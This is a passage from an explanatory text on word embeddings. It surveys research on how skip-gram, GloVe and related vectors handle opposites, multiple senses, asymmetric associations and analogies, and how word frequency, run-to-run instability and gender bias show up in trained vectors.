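Choosing contexts by grammar helped more. Levy and Goldberg had trained a version of skip-gram on pairs of words with a grammatical link, such as a verb and its object, instead of pairs that are close together. On the same corpus, this version beat the ordinary one on SimLex-999, with the largest gain on strongly associated pairs. The two versions have the same objective, so much of the confusion between similarity and association comes from the definition of context. Grammatical contexts can also help counting methods. In *Comparing Explicit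 and Predictive Distributional Semantic Models Endowed with Syntactic Contexts*, Gamallo got the best results from counts of grammatical contexts, but only on tests of finding near-synonyms.

### Opposites

Opposites are a harder case, because they are the same kind of word and also share a topic. Both *hot* and *cold* describe water, weather and drinks. Here are invented PMI values for three words:

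| | water | weather | drink | summer | winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| cold | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| chilly | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The cosine between *hot* and *cold* is 0.92, and between *cold* and *chilly* it is 0.89. *Cold* is closer to its opposite than to its near-synonym because people use *chilly* for fewer things. Changing the context window doesn't help, since *hot* and *cold* fit the same positions in a sentence and appear in texts on the same topics.

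People rate opposites as dissimilar when asked to judge similarity, but skip-gram vectors often place them close together. In SimLex-999, *shrink* and *grow* score 0.23, the lowest rating among the 333 most associated pairs. This difference is harder to see in WordSim-353 because its raters were instructed to treat opposites as similar.

The analogy tests are indirect evidence that trained vectors put many opposites close together. Vector arithmetic rarely finds answers far from the words in the question, yet it solved a third of the questions about opposites such as *up* and *down*. Still, all the models that Hill and colleagues tested by part of speech matched human judgements best on adjectives, even though many adjectives lie on a scale between opposites, such as *freezing* and *hot*.

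Opposites get similar vectors mainly because they appear in similar contexts in the training text, so a different objective or measure of similarity would have little information to distinguish them.

### One vector for several senses

Skip-gram gives *bank* one vector, whether the text is about money or rivers. The theory of its optimal scores predicts how the senses mix. Suppose that 90% of the occurrences of *bank* are about money and 10% about rivers. Its context distribution is then a weighted average:

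p(c | bank) = 0.9 × p(c | money sense) + 0.1 × p(c | river sense)

Suppose 10% of the occurrences of *bank* have the river sense and the rest have the money sense, and that *river* is 50 times as likely as chance near the river sense and half as likely as chance near the money sense. Near *bank* as a whole, *river* is 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 5.45 times as likely as chance, which is a PMI of ln 5.45 ≈ 1.70. Averaging the PMI values of the two senses with the same weights would give −0.23. The rare sense affects the word's PMI much more than its share of the occurrences suggests, because the ratios are averaged before the logarithm reduces the large ones.

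In 2016, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues, who had proposed the random-walk model, tested how a word's senses combine in its vector. They replaced two unrelated words with one artificial word throughout a corpus and retrained the vectors. The artificial word's vector was close to a weighted sum of the two original words' vectors.

An alternative is to train a separate vector for each sense. Eric Huang and colleagues did this in 2012 by clustering each word's contexts and treating each cluster as a different word. It is hard to decide how many senses a word has and which one a new sentence uses. Hill and colleagues had people rate words without sentences partly because any list of senses is subjective.

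Models such as BERT avoid both decisions because they give *bank* different vectors in "bank loan" and "river bank". This helps only if there is context, and Petersen and colleagues note that a bare analogy question gives so little that the intended sense may be unclear even to a person.

### Association has a direction

The cosine between *stork* and *baby* is the same in either order, but *stork* makes people think of *baby* much more often than *baby* makes them think of *stork*. In 1977 the psychologist Amos Tversky reported the same asymmetry in judgements of similarity, with people judging North Korea to be more similar to China than China is to North Korea.

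Griffiths, Steyvers and Tenenbaum, in *Topics in Semantic Representation* (2007), showed that latent semantic analysis can't reproduce such patterns. They used a large word-association experiment, in which more than 85% of the pairs were at least ten times as strong in one direction as in the other. Nematzadeh, Meylan and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating Vector-Space Models of Word Representation*, repeated the tests with word2vec and GloVe. To give the vectors a chance, they replaced cosine with a probability that depends on direction:

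p(b | a) = exp(b · a) / Σ exp(x · a)

where the sum runs over the vectors x of all the words. They then compared the ratio p(b | a) / p(a | b) with the same ratio in the human data for 7,096 pairs. These are the correlations:

| Training text | Skip-gram | CBOW | GloVe | Topic model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School texts, 8 million words | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia, 3.9 billion words | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.43 | not tested |

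The formula allows only a simple kind of asymmetry. The dot product is the same in both directions, so it cancels from the ratio of the two probabilities and leaves one word's sum divided by the other's. Each word therefore contributes the same number whatever word it is paired with. If a leads to b ten times as often as b leads to a, and the same is true of b and c, then a must lead to c a hundred times as often as c leads to a, a rule that human associations don't have to follow.

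The perfect symmetry comes from cosine, but replacing cosine reproduced only part of the human pattern. Nematzadeh and colleagues think GloVe did better because its objective uses ratios of conditional probabilities.

Skip-gram predicted the overall strength of word associations better than plain co-occurrence frequencies did, but its correlation was only about 0.25, compared with 0.20 to 0.21 for the frequencies. The answer people gave most often to a cue typically ranked 21st among 3,951 candidates with Wikipedia vectors and 23rd with the plain frequencies.

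### *Asteroid*, *belt* and *buckle*

Distances also obey the triangle inequality, meaning that the direct distance between two points is never longer than the route through a third. Angles between vectors obey the same rule. If *belt* has a cosine of 0.9 with both *asteroid* and *buckle*, each angle is about 26 degrees, so *asteroid* and *buckle* are at most 52 degrees apart and their cosine is at least 0.62. People associate *asteroid* with *belt* and *belt* with *buckle*, but hardly ever *asteroid* with *buckle*.

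The constraint is strict only when the similarities are high. With two cosines of 0.7, the third can be as low as −0.02.

In the human data, Nematzadeh and colleagues found many word triples in which two pairs were strongly associated and the third pair hardly at all. With word2vec and GloVe, the third pair was never weak when the first two were very strong, even when association was measured by the probability instead of cosine. The topic model and the raw co-occurrence frequencies reproduced the human pattern. A topic model can assign *belt* to an astronomy topic and a clothing topic without bringing the other words in one topic closer to those in the other. The text therefore contains the distinction between the two uses of *belt*, but the trained vectors lose it by putting both at one point.

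### Human ratings of parallelograms

In 1973, before word2vec, the psychologists David Rumelhart and Adele Abrahamson proposed that analogies form parallelograms, using a small map of animal names based on human judgements. Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, tested whether this describes how people compare relations. They showed people two word pairs at a time, such as *kitten* and *cat* beside *chick* and *chicken*, and asked them to rate the similarity of the two relationships from 1 to 7. They collected about 10 ratings for each of 6,200 comparisons. The average rating was 5.01 for pairs with the same specific relation, 4.02 for pairs with different relations of the same general type, and 2.70 for pairs with relations of different types.

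The researchers then correlated these ratings with the cosines between the pairs' offsets, using Google's released word2vec vectors. The correlation was strongest for the relation between a person and a tool, such as *farmer* and *tractor*. Cosine did not predict the ratings at all for similar words (*car*, *auto*), contrasts (*old*, *young*) or things paired with a quality they lack (*fire*, *cold*).

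Cosine similarity fails on similar words because it compares only the directions of the offsets. Synonyms have nearly the same vector, so the offset between them is short and its direction is mostly noise. Chen and colleagues also tried the distance between the two offsets, which takes length into account. This improved the results for contrasts and missing qualities, though these relations still fit worse than most other types. It also worked very well for relations of place and time, such as *library* and *book*, but no single measure suited all the relations.

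In *Parallelograms revisited* (2020), Peterson, Chen and Griffiths added an experiment in which people completed analogies themselves. For each of the 858 questions, the researchers ranked the whole vocabulary by the parallelogram rule and by a simpler rule that ignored the example pair and favoured words close to the third word, much like one of Linzen's baselines. When the two rules ranked a human answer differently, the simpler rule ranked it higher 54% of the time with word2vec and 57% with GloVe. The parallelogram was slightly better at predicting the most common answer, but the difference was not statistically significant.

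Peterson and colleagues describe the word2vec vectors as skip-gram, but Nematzadeh and colleagues say that Google trained the released vectors with CBOW. The results may therefore not be about skip-gram itself, although the limits of the geometry apply to both models.

#### Relations also depend on order

Peterson and colleagues tested whether comparisons between relations are symmetric. They collected about 50 ratings in each order for each of 500 comparisons. Order made a statistically significant difference in 75, against about 25 expected by chance. For example, people who saw *angry* and *smile* first rated their relation as fairly similar to that between *exhausted* and *run* (4.76), while those who saw the opposite order gave a rating of 2.36. The researchers suggest that the first pair determines which relation people look for. An angry person doesn't want to smile and an exhausted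 one doesn't want to run, but running makes people exhausted and smiling doesn't make them angry.

Relations can break the triangle inequality too. People rated these three analogies as follows:

| Analogy | Mean rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| nurse, patient and mother, baby | 5.55 |
| mother, baby and frog, tadpole | 6.35 |
| nurse, patient and frog, tadpole | 2.45 |

*Mother* and *baby* are related by caring, like the first pair, and by parenthood, like the last. To test the inequality, Peterson and colleagues rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and assumed that similarity falls exponentially with distance. The inequality then requires the lowest similarity to be at least the product of the other two. Here the lowest similarity is 0.24, which is less than the product, 0.76 × 0.89 = 0.68. Nine of their twelve sets of three pairs violated the inequality by a statistically significant margin.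 The exact count depends on the exponential assumption, and the researchers chose the sets because they expected violations.

Training on more text wouldn't fix either problem, because a fixed vector for each word gives each pair one offset, and any ordinary distance between offsets is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. Peterson and colleagues point out that a model could still use vectors if it let the context change which relation a pair represents.

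#### Making analogies and judging them

People may recognise good analogies more reliably than they produce them. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) gave six language models the questions that Peterson and colleagues had used, then asked people to rate many of the human and machine answers. Five models' answers scored higher than the human ones, by 0.08 to 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. The advantage disappeared when the researchers compared only the most common answers, so it came mainly from the many weak answers that people gave.

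Liu and colleagues measured how parallel the offsets were in GloVe vectors. People tended to rate the models' answers higher than the human answers where the models' answers fitted the parallelogram better. Closeness to the third word was not linked to higher ratings. The correlation between parallel offsets and ratings is weak, at 0.19, and accounts for about 4% of the variation in ratings.

The simpler rule, closeness to the third word, had looked better at predicting human answers because it overtook the parallelogram further down the list of candidates. Among the first 33 candidates, the parallelogram found more of the answers that people gave. GloVe's first candidate was the human answer 4.8% of the time. Training an extra transformation of the vectors on about 123,000 analogies raised this to 9.8%, but that training used examples of relations as well as ordinary text.

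Liu and colleagues measured offsets between the context-dependent vectors inside four of the language models. When each model read the words one at a time, these offsets predicted the ratings much less well than GloVe's did, with standardised effects of 0.03 to 0.09 against 0.19. They did even worse when the model read the words within the analogy. The language models' good answers therefore don't seem to depend on parallel offsets in their own vectors.

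## What inspection of trained vectors shows: word frequency, instability and social bias

Some of what a trained vector encodes has little to do with meaning. Researchers learned this by measuring the lengths of vectors and the angles between them, training the same model many times, and looking for directions that line up with a social category such as gender.

### A narrow cone

Mimno and Thompson trained skip-gram with five negatives on a 100-million-character sample of Wikipedia. They took the input vectors of 400 words, 100 from each of four frequency bands, and computed the dot product of each vector with the average of all 400. All the results were clearly positive, whereas about half would be negative if the vectors pointed evenly in all directions. The input vectors therefore lie in a narrow cone around one direction. The output vectors had negative dot products with the same average,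 so they point away from it.

Negative sampling drives the centre vectors and output vectors apart. At the start of training every score is close to 0, so the model gives each pair, real or false, a probability of about 0.5 of being real. One real pair then pulls the centre vector towards an output vector, while five false pairs each push it away from another output vector just as hard. The output vectors move in the same way. This continues until most scores are negative, and by then each false pair pushes less and each real pair pulls more. For *tuesday*, the average pull settled at 0.693 and the average push at 0.138, so five false pairs (0.69 in total) balanced one real pair almost exactly. For *the*, the balance was looser, at 0.58 against 0.91.

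This fits the optimal score of PMI minus ln k, in which five negatives lower every score by 1.61. A single shared dimension can produce that shift for every pair, for example if each input vector has the value 1.27 there and each output vector has −1.27. More negatives require a larger shift, and Mimno and Thompson found that the dot products with the average rose steadily as the number of negatives increased from one to fifteen. Vector length had a much smaller effect. In GloVe, which doesn't use negative sampling, the two sets of vectors did not separate.

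A shared component makes cosines harder to interpret. If two vectors each combine a shared part of length 1 with an unrelated part of length 1, their cosine is 0.5 even though the words have nothing in common. Rankings suffer less, because the shared part raises nearly all cosines together. When Mimno and Thompson subtracted the average vector from every word, the correlation with human ratings fell from 0.283 to 0.271 on SimLex-999 and rose from 0.556 to 0.575 on MEN. It is therefore reasonable to compare cosines within one model, but the same cosine can mean different things in different models.

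### Word frequency changes length and direction

According to the argument from separate regressions, a word's best input vector depends on the shares of its contexts and not on its frequency. Wilson and Schakel (2015), in *Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings*, tested how frequency affects vectors trained with CBOW. In 482 million words of Wikipedia, they replaced every occurrence of a word such as *squad* with one of a family of invented words. The first replaced about half of the occurrences, the next a quarter, the next an eighth, and so on. The invented words all have the same contexts and differ only in frequency.

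Their vectors still differed. More frequent words had longer vectors, and direction also changed gradually with frequency, so the most common and rarest words in a family had the least similar vectors. In another experiment, Wilson and Schakel kept a word's frequency fixed but moved a growing share of its occurrences to random places in the text, and its vector became shorter. A long vector can therefore mean that a word is common or that its contexts are distinctive.

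This experiment supports the random-walk model over the theorem of Ethayarajh and colleagues on the disputed link between vector length and word frequency, but only for CBOW with subsampling turned off.

Cosine similarity ignores a vector's length, but word frequency also affects its direction. In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings and Its Impact on Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) trained skip-gram on 1.2 billion words of Wikipedia, grouped the vocabulary by frequency, and averaged the cosines of 500 random word pairs for each combination of groups. Pairs of frequent words had the highest average. To test whether this was because frequent words are closer in meaning, the team shuffled all the words of the corpus, which keeps each word's frequency but destroys its contexts, and trained again. The average cosine still depended on frequency, and words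 with about 10,000 occurrences or more were again highly similar to one another. The dependence appeared in all 36 combinations of skip-gram settings that they tried.

The theory suggests why. In shuffled text every word has the same context distribution, so the best vectors would all be identical and every cosine would be 1. Frequent words have enough examples to come close to this, but a rare word has only a small sample of random neighbours, and its vector fits the chance patterns in that sample. Valentini and colleagues give a similar explanation for the wide scatter of the rare words. In real text, both effects presumably add to the effect of meaning, so a low cosine between a rare word and a common one is weak evidence that their meanings differ.

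*Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* (2016) makes a related point with a formula for the typical frequency rank of a word's nearest neighbours:

neighbour rank ≈ 1000 × (word rank)^0.17

The paper concludes that words of similar frequency look more alike than their meanings justify, but the formula implies only a loose link between a word's frequency and that of its neighbours. The neighbours of the 100th most frequent word have a typical frequency rank of about 2,200, and those of the 10,000th about 4,800.

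Word frequency also distorts cosines in later models, though not always in the same direction. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity for High Frequency Words* (2022) reports that cosines between BERT's context-dependent vectors underestimate similarity for frequent words, relative to human judgements.

### Different neighbours on every run

Skip-gram starts from random values and draws random negatives, so two runs on the same text give different vectors. The lists of nearest neighbours change as well, so the runs differ by more than a rotation, which would leave those lists the same.

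Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2018), in *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings*, define a word's stability as the share of its ten nearest neighbours that two models have in common. They trained word2vec three times on arts articles from the *New York Times*, changing only the random starting values. For *international*, the three pairs of models shared three, four and five neighbours, giving an average stability of 40%. Only *metropolitan* and *national* were on all three lists.

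One study compared models for 2,521 words across seven collections of text, three methods and five vector lengths to find out what affects stability. GloVe was the most stable method, followed closely by compressed PPMI, while word2vec was much less stable. Models trained on the same kind of text agreed much more than models trained on different kinds. Frequency alone explained less than 1% of the variation in stability, and even words with 100 to 200 occurrences were often unstable. All the factors together explained about 30%.

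Antoniak and Mimno (2018), in *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, were interested in a particular use of word vectors. Historians and social scientists train them on a small collection of texts and read the nearest neighbours as evidence of how its authors thought. Antoniak and Mimno chose six such collections, including court opinions, newspaper sections and Reddit forums, and trained 50 models for each combination of collection, method and one of three settings:

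| Setting | What changes between runs | Source of variation it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | nothing in the text | the algorithm's own randomness |
| Shuffled | the order of the documents | order |
| Bootstrap | which documents are present | the choice of documents |

A bootstrap sample contains as many documents as the collection, but each document is put back after it is drawn. Some documents therefore appear several times, and any given document is missing from about 37% of the samples.

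Shuffling added little to the algorithm's own randomness. Bootstrapping increased the variation for all four methods, though less for PPMI, which already varied the most. These are the ten nearest skip-gram neighbours of *pregnancy* in three of the bootstrap runs, on opinions from a United States federal appeals court:

| Run | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|
| 1 | viability, pregnancies, abortion, abortions, fetus, gestation, surgery, expiration, sudden, fetal |
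| 5 | trimester, surgery, incarceration, visit, arrival, pain, headaches, birthday, neck, tenure |
| 7 | abdomen, tenure, stepfather, wife, groin, throat, grandmother, daughter, panic, jaw |

The lists from runs 1 and 7 have no word in common. A researcher who had only the list from run 1 might conclude that these judges connect pregnancy with abortion law, while one who had only the list from run 5 might conclude that they connect it with prison visits. The collection holds about 20 million words but fewer than 10,000 opinions, all long, and a word such as *incarceration* may be common in a few of them and rare elsewhere. Sampling single sentences instead of whole documents reduced the variation, and cutting a collection to a fifth of its size increased it.

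Antoniak and Mimno recommend training on many bootstrap samples and reporting the average cosine and its spread. In their tests, about 20 samples were enough. Researchers need to average the cosines rather than the vectors, because each run places its vectors in a differently rotated space. Averaging does not remove errors that every run shares, such as the effect of frequency.

Instability matters less when the vectors are only the first layer of a larger network. Wendlandt and colleagues trained a network to label parts of speech, and it reached 95.5% accuracy when training could adjust the word vectors and 85.0% when they were frozen. When training could adjust the vectors, the unstable ones changed the most.

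### A direction for gender

The best-known inspection of word vectors concerns gender. The example of *computer programmer* and *homemaker* depends on the rule that bars the question words as answers, but *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* also contains a measure that doesn't use analogies. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues worked with Google's released word2vec vectors, scaled to length 1. They took ten pairs of words, among them *she* and *he*, *daughter* and *son*, and *Mary* and *John*. The offsets of these pairs are not parallel, so the researchers applied principal component analysis to them and kept the strongest direction, which accounted for most of the variation. Call it g, with length 1. A word's gender component is its dot product with g, and the bias of a set N of words that ought to be neutral is the average size of that component:

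DirectBias = (1/|N|) Σ |cos(w, g)|

For 327 occupations, the average lean was 0.08. This is small, since vectors spread evenly over all directions of a 300-dimensional space would average about 0.05. The order of the occupations along the line from *he* to *she* is more informative. Those nearest the female end were *homemaker*, *nurse* and *receptionist*, and those nearest the male end were *maestro*, *skipper* and *protege*. Positions on this line correlated at 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation is. The positions in GloVe vectors trained on web pages correlated at 0.81 with those in the Google vectors, so the pattern isn't specific to one corpus or method.

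### Associations that match human reaction times

Psychologists use the Implicit Association Test to measure associations that people may not admit to. Participants sort words as fast as they can, and they are quicker when one key stands for two things they connect, such as flowers and pleasant words. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) adapted the test to word vectors in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, reusing the psychologists' word lists. *Science* published the final paper in 2017.

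Let A be a list of pleasant words and B a list of unpleasant ones. The association of a word w is

s(w) = average cos(w, a) − average cos(w, b)

where a runs over A and b over B. For two lists of target words, X (flowers) and Y (insects), the effect size is

d = (average s over X − average s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

Suppose two flowers have associations of 0.10 and 0.02, and two insects have 0.00 and −0.08. The averages are 0.06 and −0.04, the standard deviation of all four is 0.064, and d = 0.10 / 0.064 = 1.56. The maximum possible d is 2. To check whether a result could be due to chance, the test randomly reassigns the target words to the two lists many times and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the original.

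The researchers used GloVe vectors trained on web text. These are some of their effect sizes beside those of the original experiments:

| More pleasant, less pleasant | People | GloVe vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Musical instruments, weapons | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| European American names, African American names | 1.17 | 1.41 |

The two columns agree in direction, but Caliskan-Islam and colleagues rule out comparing the effect sizes directly. The human figures are based on differences in reaction time among 26 to 32 participants, and the vector figures on differences among words.

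Word frequency can distort these scores. Valentini and colleagues measured gender bias with the formula for s(w), using only *she* and *he* as the two lists. They then deleted random sentences containing *he* to cut its frequency from about 12 million to 1 million, 100,000 and 10,000, while *she* stayed above 3 million. Random deletion makes *he* rarer without changing the kinds of sentence it appears in. With skip-gram, the bias of frequent words shifted towards *she* as *he* became rarer, while the bias of other words hardly moved. With GloVe, the ranking could reverse, so that *war* and *battle* scored as more female than *hostess*. The effect also appeared for *african* against *european* and *rich* against *poor*. Valentini and colleagues suggest choosing lists of similar frequency, or duplicating documents until the frequencies match.

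Word frequency may partly explain the result for names. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues had to drop several African American names because they were too rare in the corpus, and the remaining ones may also be rarer than the European American names. Frequency is unlikely to explain everything, though, because the vectors also match human associations with flowers and instruments, which do not involve social prejudice.

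### Removing the direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues also tried to remove the bias. For every word that ought to be neutral, they subtracted the gender component and rescaled the vector to length 1:

new w = (w − (w · g) g) / |w − (w · g) g|

They then adjusted pairs such as *grandmother* and *grandfather* so that the two words differ only along g. If m is the pair's average vector without its gender component, the new vectors are

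m + √(1 − |m|²) g and m − √(1 − |m|²) g

A neutral word now has a dot product of 0 with g, so it is exactly as close to *grandmother* as to *grandfather*. But the adjustment also removes real differences, such as the use of *grandfather* as a verb in "to grandfather a regulation".

By its own measure the procedure is perfect. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, looked instead at how the neutral words lie relative to one another. They labelled words as male or female by their original position on the line from *he* to *she*, and checked how much of that labelling they could recover afterwards:

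| Check | Original vectors | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the 1,000 most gendered words into two clusters | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| Predicting the labels of 4,000 words from 1,000 examples | 98.3% | 88.9% |
| Correlation between a word's original lean and its share of male neighbours | 0.741 | 0.686 |

Guessing would score 50% on both the clusters and the predictions. The vector for *nurse* was no longer nearer to *she* than to *he*, but it was still near *receptionist*, *caregiver* and *teacher*. First names also kept their associations with family and career words. Gonen and Goldberg got similar results for a version of GloVe that Jieyu Zhao and colleagues had trained to confine gender to a single coordinate. For that version, the clusters matched the labels 85.6% of the time and the predictions matched them 96.5% of the time.

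Much of the similarity between words survives removal of the gender component because that component contributes little to their dot product. Suppose the first coordinate represents gender, and take the invented unit vectors *nurse* = (0.28, 0.96, 0) and *receptionist* = (0.28, 0.768, 0.576). Their cosine is 0.82. Removing the first coordinate and rescaling gives (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0.8, 0.6), whose cosine is 0.80. The gender component contributed only 0.28 × 0.28 = 0.08 to the original dot product, even though 0.28 is large compared with the gender component of the average occupation.

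Removing the gender component from word vectors substantially reduces the similarity between some pairs of words that have little else in common. Bolukbasi and colleagues calculated that it eliminates 67% of the similarity between *receptionist* and *softball*.

Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction measures a word's gender association but doesn't determine it. Words that lean female in news text also tend to share other contexts, about care, clothing or the home, and these contexts occupy other dimensions. Deleting the gender dimension therefore leaves traces of gender, unlike in the attribute model of Korchinski and colleagues, where each attribute affects a word's contexts independently. A program that sorts job applications could still learn to prefer men from such words, even if it never used *he* or *she*.

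Not everything left over is prejudice. The words with the strongest gender leanings in the experiment included *petite*, *bra* and *breastfeeding* on one side and *rookie*, *training camp* and *knee surgery* on the other, so the two clusters partly separate clothing and motherhood from sport. Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted to keep the links among fashion words and among football words. No procedure can both keep those links and make the clusters unrecognisable, so someone has to decide which associations count as bias.

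### Where an association comes from

The female lean of *nurse* doesn't show which sentences produced it. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that *male nurse* is several times more common than *female nurse*, because people mention what they find unusual, so the lean must come from less direct contexts. It could reflect employment as well as opinion, since Caliskan-Islam and colleagues report that associations in the vectors track the actual proportion of women in different occupations. They suggest that people might pick up prejudices from language in the same way, but the match between vectors and reaction times could equally arise because prejudiced people wrote the text.

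To identify a cause, researchers have to change something and retrain, as Wilson and Schakel did with invented words and Valentini and colleagues did by shuffling. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) does this for social bias by estimating how a bias score would change if particular documents were missing from the training text.
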